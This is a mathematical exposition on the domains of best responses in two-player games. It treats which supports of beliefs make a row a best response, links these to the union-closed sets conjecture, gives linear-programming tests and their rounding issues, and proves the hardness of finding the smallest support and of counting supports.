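There are 61 possible domains for three columns. If a domain contains {1, 2, 3}, the only other requirement is that if two single columns are members, so is the pair they form. There are 8 such domains with no single column, 3 × 8 = 24 with one, 3 × 4 = 12 with two and 1 with all three, which makes 45. If a domain does not contain {1, 2, 3}, it can have at most one pair. There are 4 such domains without a pair (the empty domain and three with one single column) and 3 × 4 = 12 with one pair, since each of the pair's two columns may or may not also be a member on its own. The total is 45 + 4 + 12 = 61.

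### A column that many supports share

Union-closed families like these are the subject of a well-known open problem, the union-closed sets conjecture, usually attributed to Peter Frankl. It states that every finite union-closed family with at least one nonempty set has an element that belongs to at least half of its sets. For a domain, this would mean that some column is in at least half of the supports. In D(Pass), each horse is in three of the four supports, and in D(Bet 1), horse 1 is in all of them.

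At most, one could hope to guarantee that some column is in half of a domain's supports. Quanta Magazine's *Long Out of Math, an AI Programmer Cracks a Pure Math Problem* (2023) gives the example of all 1,024 subsets of ten elements, where each element is in exactly 512. If a row is a best response to each of ten columns, its domain contains all of these subsets except the empty set, so each column is in 512 of 1,023 supports.

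Leaving out the empty set does not affect Frankl's conjecture. Suppose a union-closed family with N members, including the empty set, is a counterexample, so its most common element is in a fraction f < 1/2 of the members. We can take t copies of the family on disjoint sets of elements and form all unions of one member from each copy. The new family has Nᵗ members, and its most common elements are still in a fraction f of them. Removing the empty set raises this fraction only to f·Nᵗ/(Nᵗ − 1), which is still below 1/2 if t is large enough. The remaining sets form a union-closed family of nonempty sets, which is the domain of some row by the construction above. Frankl's conjecture is therefore equivalent to the statement that whenever a row is a best response to some belief, at least one column is in at least half of the supports in the row's domain.

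In 2022, Justin Gilmer proved that some element always belongs to at least 1% of the sets. Until then, the share that mathematicians could prove had depended on the number of sets in the family. *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026) explains his method, which applies directly to domains. If two supports are drawn independently from D(x), with every member equally likely, their union is also in D(x). Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is, and a draw from a family has the most entropy when all members are equally likely. But if every column were in only a small share of the supports, the union would have more entropy than a single draw, which is impossible.

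A calculation with one column suggests how far this argument can go. If a column is in a share p of the supports, it is in the union of two independent draws with probability 2p − p². It is harder to predict whether the union contains the column than whether a single draw does if 2p − p² is closer to 1/2 than p is. This is true for small p, until 2p − p² = 1 − p at p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38197. Three groups of researchers independently showed that the full argument reaches this value.

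Later improvements come from making the draws of the two sets dependent. *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture* (Costa and Sadhu, 2026) gives the best share so far, proving that some element always belongs to more than 0.38288 of the sets. In a domain with 1,000 supports, at least one column is therefore in 383 or more. The paper also shows that the inequality in its proof cannot give more than about 0.382885, so reaching one half will take a different idea. *The weighted union-set conjecture is false* (Wang, 2026) disproves a weighted generalization of the conjecture. This does not refute the original, because a lower bound for the weighted version would have implied one for the original, but not the other way round.

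For many domains, some column is known to be in at least half of the supports. If a domain contains the single-column support {a}, adding a to the supports that lack it gives distinct supports that contain it, so a is in at least half of the supports. If a domain contains a pair {a, b}, adding both columns to the supports that contain neither gives distinct supports that contain both. At least as many supports therefore contain both columns as contain neither, so supports contain at least one of the two columns on average, and a or b must be in at least half of them. MathWorld's *Union-Closed Sets Conjecture* attributes this case to Sarvate and Renaud (1989). A domain also has such a column if each of its supports contains at least half of the columns in R(x), because those columns are then, on average, in at least half of the supports.

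By the size bound, in a game with two or three rows, any row that is ever a best response has a support of at most two columns in its domain. Some column is therefore in at least half of the supports in that domain, no matter how many columns the game has. The conjecture also holds for all families on at most 12 elements, which covers every game with up to 12 columns, so a counterexample would need at least four rows and 13 columns.

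## Testing one support with a linear program

When a game is too large to draw and its regions have too many corners to list, we can still test one support at a time. Aras and colleagues do this with a linear program they call LP2(s₁, s₀), where s₁ is a set of columns that must have positive probability and s₀ is a set of columns that must have probability zero. To test a support S for row x, we put the columns of S in s₁ and all the others, N∖S, in s₀.

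The unknowns are the probabilities q₁, …, qₙ and one further number, ε. The program maximises ε subject to these constraints:

1. Aₓ′·q ≤ Aₓ·q for every row x′ other than x
2. q₁ + … + qₙ = 1
3. qⱼ ≥ ε for every column j in s₁
4. qₖ = 0 for every column k in s₀
5. qⱼ ≥ 0 for every column j

Constraints 1, 2 and 5 describe the region P(x), and constraint 4 excludes the columns in s₀. Constraint 3 keeps ε at or below every probability on s₁, so ε equals the smallest of them at the maximum. LP2 therefore maximizes the smallest probability on s₁ while keeping x a best response.

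The 2006 paper prints only the first four constraints. These are enough when s₁ and s₀ together contain every column, because a positive ε then rules out negative probabilities, but they can give a wrong answer when some columns are in neither set. Suppose that row x pays (0, 0) and the only other row pays (1, 2), which strictly dominates x. Without constraint 5, the "belief" (2, −1) is feasible in LP2({1}, ∅). Against it the other row yields 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, no more than x, so the program returns a positive ε for a row that is never a best response. From here on, LP2 includes constraint 5.

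### Why the program needs ε

A column is in the support if its probability is greater than zero, but a linear program allows only ≤, ≥ and =. The documentation for Gurobi, a widely used solver, gives two reasons for not allowing strict inequalities. First, a problem with strict inequalities may have no optimal solution. For example, there is no smallest q₃ > 0, because half of any positive number is smaller and still positive. Second, solvers round numbers and accept small errors, so they cannot distinguish q₃ > 0 from q₃ ≥ 0.

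Gurobi advises users who need a strict inequality to choose a threshold, such as 0.001. For supports, any fixed threshold can fail. Suppose that the brokers leave and that the bet on horse 1 gains one unit if that horse wins and loses 9,999 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 10,000q₁ − 9,999, so it is a best response only if q₁ ≥ 0.9999. The support {1, 2, 3} is still in the bet's domain, but no belief that gives every horse at least 0.001 makes the bet a best response. LP2 avoids this problem because its threshold is a variable. The optimal threshold here is 0.00005, at the belief (0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005).

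Nalbach, Ábrahám and Kremer (2021) prove in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Linear Programming for Strict Inequalities* that the same method works for any system of linear inequalities. They replace each strict inequality p < b by p + ε ≤ b. Any solution of the new system with ε > 0 also solves the old one. In the other direction, a solution of the old system leaves a positive gap between p and b in each strict inequality, and because there are finitely many gaps, the smallest can serve as ε. They also point out that multiplying a strict inequality by a constant changes the possible values of ε but not the solutions of the original system. Rewriting the constraints this way can therefore change the size of ε, but not whether it can be positive.

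A support S belongs to D(x) exactly when LP2(S, N∖S) has a positive optimum. If S belongs to D(x), some belief q with support S makes x a best response. This q satisfies all the constraints, with ε equal to its smallest probability on S, so the optimum is positive. The maximum exists because ε is at most 1/|S|. Conversely, if the optimum is positive, the optimal solution contains a belief in P(x) that is positive on every column of S and zero elsewhere, and this belief puts S in D(x).

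### A positive optimum, an infeasible program and an optimum of zero

To test Pass with the support {1, 2}, we set q₃ = 0. Pass always yields 0, so Bet 1 and Bet 2 must each yield at most 0. These conditions give q₁ ≤ q₂ and q₂ ≤ q₁, respectively. The only belief that satisfies both is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the optimum is ε = 1/2, and {1, 2} belongs to D(Pass).

With the support {1}, constraints 2 and 4 leave only the belief (1, 0, 0). Bet 1 then yields 1 and Pass yields 0, which violates constraint 1. The program is infeasible, so {1} is not in D(Pass).

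For Broker B with the support {1, 2, 3}, s₀ is empty. The only belief in P(Broker B) is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the program is feasible, but q₃ must be 0. Since ε cannot exceed q₃, the optimum is 0, and {1, 2, 3} is not in D(Broker B).

The last two supports are both missing from the domains, but for different reasons. If LP2(S, N∖S) is infeasible, no belief confined to S makes x a best response, so neither S nor any of its subsets belongs to D(x). For example, the program is infeasible for Bet 3 with support {1, 2}, because Bet 3 is then certain to lose, and this result also excludes {1} and {2}. If the optimum is zero, x is a best response to some belief confined to S, but all such beliefs give zero probability to a common column of S. Otherwise, by the union rule, S would be in D(x).

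This distinction depends on constraint 5. For the row (0, 0) and its rival (1, 2), LP2({1, 2}, ∅) is infeasible with constraint 5, but without it the optimum is −1, at (2, −1).

### Finding the relevancy set

Aras and colleagues write that computing the relevancy set R(x), the union of the supports in D(x), takes exponential time in the worst case, as does computing D(x). They offer a faster test that settles some columns. It modifies LP1, their program for checking whether x is ever a best response, which maximises the lead of x over its closest rival. To test a column y, they add the constraint q_y = 0 and call the result Mod LP1. If x is sometimes a best response but its maximum lead in Mod LP1 is negative, every belief that makes x a best response gives y positive probability, so y is in R(x).

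The test shows that horse 1 is in R(Broker B). If horse 1 cannot win, Broker B loses at least 0.5 and Pass loses nothing, so the lead is negative. The test is inconclusive for Pass and horse 3. When q₃ = 0, one of the other two horses has a probability of at least 1/2, so Pass can at best tie with the bet on that horse. It does so at (1/2, 1/2, 0), where the optimum is 0. Aras and colleagues acknowledge that a nonnegative result leaves the question open. Horse 3 is in R(Pass), because Pass is also a best response to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

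A negative result shows that y is in *every* support in the domain, but y belongs to R(x) if it is in just one. Aras and colleagues report that running the test for each column in random games almost always gave R(x) = N, but the test alone cannot have established this. In any game, some row is a best response to column 1 alone. That row's domain contains {1}, so for that row the test can confirm only column 1. Their conclusion about R(x) is still plausible, because a nonempty relevancy set can leave out a column only if there is an exact tie, which is rare. Their table of results refers to a "Mod LP2", which the paper does not define, so the experiments may have used another program.

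Collecting the supports of the beliefs that Mod LP1 returns does not repair the test. These supports all lie in R(x) when the optimum is not negative, but they can miss other members of R(x). The method finds all three horses for Pass, but it fails when x has payoffs (3, 2, 1) and its only rival has payoffs (0, 0, 0). The lead of x is greatest when column 1 is certain or, if column 1 is excluded, when column 2 is certain. The three runs therefore never return a belief that includes column 3, although x is a best response to every belief.

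For the columns that Mod LP1 leaves open, Aras and colleagues run LP2 with many combinations of s₁ and s₀, which makes the running time exponential. These combinations are unnecessary, because to find out whether column y is in some support, we only need to require that q_y is positive. The program LP2({y}, ∅) does this and leaves the other columns free. Its optimum is the largest probability that column y can have while x is a best response, and y belongs to R(x) exactly when this optimum is positive. For Pass and horse 3, it is 1/2.

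| Row | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bet 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bet 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pass | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Broker A | infeasible | infeasible | infeasible |
| Broker B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Solving at most n linear programs therefore determines R(x) in polynomial time. Fewer are often enough, because every column in the support of a belief that a program returns is in R(x). Aras and colleagues suggest a similar method in a footnote, solving LP1 first and using LP2 only for the columns that LP1's solution leaves out.

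### One program for all the columns

A single, slightly larger program finds the whole relevancy set. It replaces the probabilities by weights z₁, …, zₙ, which must be nonnegative but need not sum to 1, and adds an unknown tⱼ for each column. The program maximises t₁ + … + tₙ subject to

- Aₓ′·z ≤ Aₓ·z for every row x′ other than x,
- tⱼ ≤ zⱼ and 0 ≤ tⱼ ≤ 1 for every column j.

At the optimum, tⱼ = 1 for the columns in R(x) and tⱼ = 0 for all the others. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not affect whether they satisfy the first constraint, so any permitted weights that are not all zero become a belief in P(x) when we divide them by their sum. Hence zⱼ, and therefore tⱼ, must be 0 for every column outside R(x). By the union rule, some belief in P(x) has support R(x). Dividing it by its smallest positive probability gives weights of at least 1 on every column of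 R(x), so all of those tⱼ can equal 1 at once. The optimal value is therefore the number of columns in R(x).

For Pass, the weights (1, 1, 1) give an optimum of 3. For Broker B, the weights (1, 1, 0) give 2. For Broker A, only (0, 0, 0) satisfies the constraints, and the optimum is 0.

The program works only because the weights need not sum to 1. If they did, the sum of the tⱼ could not exceed 1, and every belief in P(x) would reach this maximum with tⱼ = qⱼ. For Bet 1, the belief (1, 0, 0) would then give the same total as (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), although only the second shows that all three horses are in the relevancy set.

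The general method comes from Freund, Roundy and Todd (1985), *Identifying the set of always-active constraints in a system of linear inequalities*. An inequality is always active if it holds with equality at every feasible point. When P(x) is not empty, the columns outside R(x) are exactly those for which qⱼ ≥ 0 is always active. Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2018) state and prove the general version in *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*, and use it to find equilibria of games whose two payoff matrices sum to a matrix of rank 1. They make the scale an explicit unknown α ≥ 1. For P(x), the weights would then have to sum to α, and if x is never a best response, the program would be infeasible instead of having an optimum of 0.

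*Affine Facial Reduction for Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary and Mixed-Binary Optimization Problems* (2024) 

gives running times for a program of this kind. In that paper's tests on 332 optimisation problems, the median time for the whole preprocessing step was 0.05 seconds for problems with up to 2,000 variables and about 12 seconds for those with 8,000 to 10,000. The program can still be slow in particular cases. On one logical satisfiability problem with 28,161 variables, it reached the five-minute time limit.

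Rescaling also removes ε from the test for a single support. S belongs to D(x) exactly when some weights satisfy the first constraint, with zⱼ ≥ 1 on S and zₖ = 0 elsewhere. Dividing a solution of LP2 by its positive ε gives such weights, and dividing the weights by their sum gives back a belief. In *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, Conitzer and Sandholm similarly drop the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 to avoid a strict inequality when testing for strict dominance.

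### Unbounded programs and rounding errors

If s₁ is empty, constraint 3 disappears and nothing limits ε. LP2(∅, s₀) then tests whether x is a best response to some belief that puts no probability on the columns in s₀. If such a belief exists, the program is unbounded, and code that checks for a positive optimum will not find one. With the added constraint ε ≤ 1, the optimum is 1 if such a belief exists, and the program is infeasible otherwise. This constraint changes nothing when s₁ contains a column, because no probability exceeds 1.

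Rounding is harder to deal with. Solvers usually accept solutions that violate constraints by up to a small amount called the feasibility tolerance. Gurobi's default is 10⁻⁶, and AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility* gives 10⁻⁹ as the smallest value allowed. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* warns that violations can exceed the tolerance in badly conditioned problems, where small errors grow during the calculation.

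A solver's tolerance can make a zero optimum look positive. For Broker B with the support {1, 2, 3}, the true optimum is 0. At the belief (0.5, 0.499995, 0.000005), Broker B yields −0.000001, while Pass and Bet 1 yield 0. Both violations are within the default tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so a solver may return this belief with ε = 0.000005. Treating any ε above 10⁻⁶ as positive would then wrongly add {1, 2, 3} to the domain. The test with weights is safer here. It requires z₃ ≥ 1, while the comparisons with Pass and Bet 1 require 0.7z₃ ≤ 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ ≤ 0.3z₃. These constraints conflict by far more than the tolerance.

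The opposite error occurs when the true optimum is positive but tiny. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *Patience of Matrix Games*, study how small the probabilities in optimal strategies of zero-sum games must sometimes be. One of their games has five rows and five columns:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
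| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can add a sixth row, x, that yields 5/9 in every column. Mixing the five original rows with probabilities 1/9, 1/9, 2/9, 3/9 and 2/9 also yields 5/9 in every column. The weighted average payoff of these five rows is therefore 5/9 against any belief, so x is a best response only if each of them yields 5/9. This happens only at the belief (2/9, 3/9, 2/9, 1/9, 1/9). The domain of x therefore contains only the support with all five columns, and LP2 has an optimum of 1/9.

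In the version with n columns, the smallest probability is 1/(2Fₙ − 1), where Fₙ is the nth Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...). If the added row's payoff is the value of the game, Fₙ/(2Fₙ − 1), this probability is the optimum of LP2. The probability falls below 10⁻⁶ at 29 columns and below 10⁻⁹ at 44, even though every payoff outside the added row is 0 or 1. Hansen and colleagues also construct games with payoffs of 0 and 1 in which the smallest necessary probability shrinks faster than exponentially as n grows.

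When the payoffs are fractions, exact rational arithmetic avoids both errors. It stores every number as a fraction without rounding, so an optimum of zero is exactly zero, but the fractions can become very long, which slows the calculation. Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues describe in *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) how faster exact solvers do most of their calculations in rounded arithmetic and then check the result with fractions. The solver QSopt_ex, for example, increases the precision step by step until a solution passes the exact check. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced an exact mode without tolerances for linear programs with fractional data, including those in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

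Casablanca and colleagues also let their algorithm stop early, once exactly checked lower and upper bounds on the optimum are within a chosen δ of each other. For LP2, a positive lower bound shows that S belongs to the domain. If the bounds are 0 and δ, S may or may not belong, however small δ is, so the algorithm has to continue until the lower bound is positive or the upper bound reaches 0.

Without an exact solver, one can often confirm a positive result by checking the returned belief in exact fractions, after rounding it if necessary. For Pass with {1, 2}, a solver might return (0.4999999, 0.5000001, 0). This belief fails the exact check because Bet 2 yields 0.0000002 and Pass yields 0. The rounded belief (1/2, 1/2, 0) passes the check.

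## Listing a whole domain and what it costs

Aras and colleagues find the whole domain of a row x by solving LP2(S, N∖S) for every nonempty set S of columns and keeping the sets with a positive optimum. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 linear programs per row, which is 1,023 for ten columns and 1,048,575 for twenty.

Some of these programs are unnecessary. If S and T are in the domain, S ∪ T needs no test, by the union rule. If the program for S is infeasible, no subset of S needs a test either. A single column j needs only a payoff comparison, because {j} is in D(x) exactly when no row has a higher payoff than x in column j.

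Aras and colleagues suggest a further saving for nondegenerate games. Once two rows have a certain two-column support in their domains, they stop testing that support for the remaining rows. But nondegeneracy limits the number of best responses to a single *belief*, and infinitely many beliefs share a two-column support. Von Stengel's nondegenerate game with three rows and two columns is a counterexample:

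| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Best response when | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | q₂ ≤ 1/3 | {1}, {1, 2} |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1/3 ≤ q₂ ≤ 2/3 | {1, 2} |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | q₂ ≥ 2/3 | {2}, {1, 2} |

All three rows have {1, 2} in their domains, because rows 1, 2 and 3 are best responses to beliefs such as (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), respectively. If we skipped testing {1, 2} for row 3, we would list its domain as {2} and miss the equilibrium in which player 1 mixes rows 2 and 3 with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 and player 2 mixes the columns with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

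The saving is valid for a support {j} with one column, because only one belief has that support. In a nondegenerate game, {j} therefore belongs to the domain of exactly one row. In such a game, a larger support with k columns can be in the joint domain of at most k rows.

### Deciding one column at a time

If a domain is small, brute force solves most of its linear programs for supports outside the domain. A tree search rules out many supports at once by deciding column by column whether each is in the support. We put the columns chosen so far in s₁ and the rejected ones in s₀, and leave the others undecided. LP2(s₁, s₀) has a positive optimum exactly when some support in D(x) contains all of s₁ and none of s₀. If the optimum is not positive, we drop this partial choice and every support that extends it. If it is positive, we try the next column both in and out, or, if every column is decided,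 list s₁ as a member of the domain.

For Pass in the betting game, the search runs as follows. While s₁ is empty, the program again includes ε ≤ 1.

| In (s₁) | Out (s₀) | Optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | continue |
| 1 | none | 1/2 | continue |
| 1, 2 | none | 1/2 | continue |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 1/3 | list {1, 2, 3} |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 1/2 | list {1, 2} |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | continue |
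| 1, 3 | 2 | 1/2 | list {1, 3} |
| 1 | 2, 3 | infeasible | drop |
| none | 1 | 1 | continue |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | continue |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1/2 | list {2, 3} |
| 2 | 1, 3 | infeasible | drop |
| none | 1, 2 | infeasible | drop |

The tree search solves 13 programs here, while brute force needs only 7. The tree search does better when there are many columns and few supports in the domain, because the number of programs it solves depends mainly on the number of supports it lists.

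Let |D(x)| be the number of supports in the domain, and call a partial choice *live* if its program has a positive optimum. Every live choice extends to at least one support in D(x). Two live choices with the same number of decided columns extend to different supports because they differ on some column, so there are at most |D(x)| live choices for each number of decided columns from 0 to n − 1. We solve one program at the start and two to extend each of these choices by one column, for a total of at most 2n|D(x)| + 1 programs.

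We can halve this bound by using the beliefs that LP2 returns. If the belief for a live choice gives the next column positive probability, the choice with that column in is also live, and if it gives zero, the choice with that column out is live. Only the other option needs a new program, so the total is at most n|D(x)| + 1 and never more than the 2ⁿ − 1 programs of brute force. For Pass, the total is exactly 7. For a row with twenty columns that is a best response only when all twenty are equally likely, we solve 21 programs instead of 1,048,575.

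Bussieck and Lübbecke (1998), in *The vertex set of a 0/1-polytope is strongly P-enumerable*, use the same kind of tree to list the corners of polytopes whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates. They fix one coordinate at a time and solve a linear program to see whether any point of the polytope remains. Their count of at most n programs per corner omits the branches that fail. A polytope with a single corner takes 2n + 1 programs, two for each coordinate and one at the start. This does not affect their conclusion that the running time grows in proportion to the number of corners. The search also needs little memory, because it never has to look up corners it has already listed. On a workstation of the time, it listed the million or so corners of the 20-dimensional cube in less than twenty minutes, but took about eight minutes to list only 5,040 corners of a polytope that describes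 the ways of pairing seven objects with seven others.

Bussieck and Lübbecke doubted that such a search could list the corners of polytopes in general, because it would have to handle strict inequalities. Supports also involve strict inequalities, since their probabilities must be positive, but LP2 handles these with ε. Corners are difficult because a positive optimum shows that some point has the required horses in its support, but that point may not be a corner. For Pass, LP2({1, 2, 3}, ∅) has a positive optimum because the middle triangle contains (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so some support in the domain contains all three horses, but no corner of the triangle has all three in its support.

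Fukuda, Liebling and Margot (1997), in *Analysis of backtrack algorithms for listing all vertices and all faces*, proved a general version of this contrast. A search of this kind can list all the faces of a polyhedron in time proportional to their number, but to list only the corners, it has to solve an NP-complete problem for each one. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give such an algorithm for every problem in NP. Supports are like faces in this respect, because each support S in D(x) has its own face of P(x), made up of the beliefs in P(x) that put no probability outside S.

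For polytopes with 0/1 corners, Fink, Hladík and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and simpler traversal of 0/1-polytopes*, reduced the average number of optimisations per corner to about four, however many coordinates there are. Each support in a domain can also be written as a string of zeros and ones, but their method needs a fast way to find the string with the smallest total weight for any given weights on the coordinates. If every column has the same positive weight, that string is the smallest support in the domain, and finding it is NP-hard, as a proof below shows.

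### Corners and their unions

A third method lists the corners of P(x) and then forms all unions of their supports. It takes the corner supports one at a time, adding each to a list along with its unions with the sets already there. With g different corner supports, this requires at most g|D(x)| unions.

A standard program for listing corners is lrs, which uses the reverse search method of Avis and Fukuda. The simplex method for linear programming moves from corner to neighbouring corner until it reaches the best one. Reverse search follows these paths backwards from the best corner and so reaches all the others without storing them. The website *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, which finds all the equilibria of a two-player game, uses a routine from lrs.

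To read a support from a corner, we have to know exactly which probabilities are zero. The program lrs suits this because it calculates with exact integers. It starts with fast 64-bit numbers and switches to longer ones when a result might not fit (*lrsarith*, 2021).

In a nondegenerate game, lrs visits each corner once, and its running time is proportional to the number of corners, apart from a factor that is polynomial in m and n. In a degenerate game, more inequalities may hold with equality at a corner than are necessary to determine it. For example, in the triangle where Pass is a best response, two such inequalities determine a corner. At (1/2, 1/2, 0) there are four, for Bet 1, Bet 2, Broker B and q₃ ≥ 0, and any two of them determine the same point. Because lrs works with these combinations, which are called bases, it may visit a corner many times. The following three polytopes from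 *lrsarith* show how much this matters:

| Polytope | Corners | Bases visited | Bases per corner | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| km22 | 4,194,304 | 4,194,304 | 1 | 234 |
| bv7 | 5,040 | 84,707,280 | 16,807 | 1,256 |
| p8-6 | 4,452 | 110,640,628 | 24,852 | 16,152 |

No one knows whether an algorithm can list the corners of every polytope in time polynomial in the size of the input and the output. *Characterization of the Vertices and Extreme Directions of the Negative Cycles Polyhedron* (2008) proves that no algorithm can do this for unbounded polyhedra unless P = NP (every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm). Best-response regions are bounded, so this proof does not apply to them.

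Best-response regions are as varied as polytopes in general. One can shift and shrink any polytope until its coordinates are nonnegative and sum to at most 1, then give the remaining probability to an extra column. The construction used earlier for union-closed families turns the result into the best-response region of a row of zeros. An algorithm that efficiently lists the corners of any best-response region would therefore do the same for any polytope.

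A missing corner can make the domain too small, so it helps to check that a list is complete. Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026), in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, use the fact that a list is complete exactly when, for every direction, one of the listed corners is a farthest point of the polytope in that direction. Their check is typically 1.5 to 5 times as fast as listing the corners with lrs. They also note that nobody knows whether every complete list has a proof of completeness checkable in polynomial time.

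The tree search provides such a check for supports. To test a proposed list of L supports, we run LP2 on each one, then run the search until it finds a support not on the list or ends. The search takes at most about 2n(L + 1) further linear programs.

The number of corners can be much larger than the number of supports. *G-ORACLE* (2026), a paper on the design of energy systems, uses the upper bound theorem, which gives the largest number of corners a polytope can have for a given dimension and number of inequalities. For a row in a 10 × 10 game, the region has dimension 9 and is defined by 19 inequalities, so the theorem allows up to 2,002 corners, compared with 1,023 possible supports. In *G-ORACLE*'s experiments, the number of corners stayed far below the theoretical maximum.

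Whether listing corners or searching a tree takes less computation depends on the region. Consider a race with twenty horses in which the bettor can bet on any one of them at even odds or pass. Betting on horse 1 is a best response when q₁ ≥ 1/2. This region has 20 corners, which are the point where horse 1 is certain to win and the 19 even mixtures of horse 1 with another horse. The unions of the corners' supports are the 524,288 sets of horses that contain horse 1. The 20 corner supports therefore describe the whole domain, whereas a tree search has to find each of those sets separately.

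The opposite happens for a row that is a best response exactly when each of the first 19 columns has a probability between 0.04 and 0.05. Two rival rows for each of these columns are enough to enforce the limits. Column 20 has the remaining probability, between 0.05 and 0.24. The region is a stretched 19-dimensional cube with 524,288 corners, and every corner gives all twenty columns positive probability. The domain's only member is therefore the set of all twenty columns, and the tree search finds it with at most 41 programs.

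### Testing only the small supports

We can also shorten the brute-force method, but only if the game has fewer rows than columns. By the size bound, the supports in D(x) with at most m columns determine all the others, so we test only supports of up to m columns and then form all unions of those in D(x). With six rows and twenty columns, this takes 60,459 tests instead of 1,048,575. For a fixed number of rows, the number of tests is polynomial in n.

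Aras and colleagues also propose testing only supports with at most l columns, where l is small enough to keep the calculation manageable, but they do not form unions. If l is smaller than m, even forming unions may not recover the domain. In the previous section's example with six rows and five columns, the only support in the domain of row x contains all five columns, so a search with l = 2 finds no support for x. When this happens, Aras and colleagues link the row to every set of at most l columns to avoid losing an equilibrium.

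### Finding the smallest support

The size of the smallest support in D(x) is the minimum number of columns a player has to consider possible for x to be a best response. Finding the largest support takes only one linear program, because it is the relevancy set R(x). But deciding whether D(x) contains a support with at most k columns is NP-complete, as is the related question of whether a small mixture strictly dominates a row.

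The question is in NP because we can check any proposed support in polynomial time by solving LP2. To prove that it is NP-complete, we reduce from the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Given sets of columns C₁, …, Cᵣ and a number k ≥ 1, the problem is to decide whether some set of at most k columns contains at least one column from each Cᵢ.

Let row x pay 0 in every column. For each Cᵢ, add a rival row that pays 1 − k in the columns of Cᵢ and 1 in all other columns. If q(Cᵢ) is the total probability of the columns in Cᵢ, the rival's expected payoff is

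(1 − k)q(Cᵢ) + (1 − q(Cᵢ)) = 1 − k·q(Cᵢ).

Row x is therefore a best response exactly when q(Cᵢ) ≥ 1/k for every i.

- Suppose that H is a hitting set with h ≤ k columns. The belief that gives each column of H the probability 1/h gives every Cᵢ a probability of at least 1/h, which is at least 1/k. So H is in D(x).
- Conversely, suppose that S is in D(x) and has at most k columns. Every Cᵢ has positive probability under some belief with support S, so S contains a column from every Cᵢ and is a hitting set.

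The betting game without the brokers is an example of this construction, with k = 2 and the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The rival for {2, 3} is Bet 1, which pays −1 if horse 2 or 3 wins and 1 if horse 1 wins. The other two rivals are Bet 2 and Bet 3, and the row of zeros is Pass. No single horse is in all three pairs, but any two horses include at least one from each pair, so the smallest supports in D(Pass) have two horses.

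The game has r + 1 rows, so the size bound guarantees a support with at most r columns. For hitting sets, this is immediate because one can choose one column from each of the r sets.

### Counting the supports

Even counting the supports in a domain D(x) is #P-hard. The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", consists of the problems of counting solutions that can be checked in polynomial time. *Hidden Circuits and Exact Counting in Ordered Graphs* (2026) calls such solutions "certificates". A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also give one for every problem in NP, because the number of solutions shows whether there are any. Counting the supports in D(x) is itself in #P because LP2 checks each support in polynomial time.

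The proof uses partial orders, in which two elements need not be comparable. Given a partial order on the columns, let row x have payoff 0 everywhere. For each pair with column i below column j, add a rival row with payoff 1 in column i, −1 in column j and 0 elsewhere. Aras and colleagues' LP2 would contain the constraint qᵢ − qⱼ ≤ 0 for this rival, so x is a best response exactly when qᵢ ≤ qⱼ for every such pair.

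If a belief in P(x) gives column i positive probability, it does the same for every column above i. Its support is therefore an *up-set*, a set that contains everything above each of its members. Conversely, every nonempty up-set U belongs to D(x), because the uniform belief on U is in P(x). If i is below j and in U, then j is also in U and the two probabilities are equal. If i is not in U, its probability is zero, so it cannot be larger than that of j. D(x) therefore consists of all the nonempty up-sets.

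For example, let column 1 be below columns 2 and 3, which are not comparable with each other. The rivals are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), and the domain consists of {2}, {3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that counting the up-sets of a partial order is #P-complete, meaning that it is #P-hard and in #P. *A Dichotomy Theorem for Polynomial Evaluation* (2009) describes their proof, which starts from a bipartite graph, whose vertices form two groups with edges only between the groups. Placing each vertex of one group below its neighbours in the other gives a partial order. A set of vertices is independent, meaning that no edge joins two of its members, exactly when none of its members is above another in this order. Each independent set corresponds to exactly one up-set, made up of its members and everything above them, so the graph has as many independent sets as the order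 has up-sets. Counting the independent sets of a bipartite graph is #P-complete, so counting up-sets is #P-hard.

This result holds even though every payoff in the game is −1, 0 or 1 and we can easily find n supports that generate the whole domain. Each of these supports consists of a column and everything above it, and every up-set is a union of such sets. So counting the unions can be hard even when we have a short list of generating supports.

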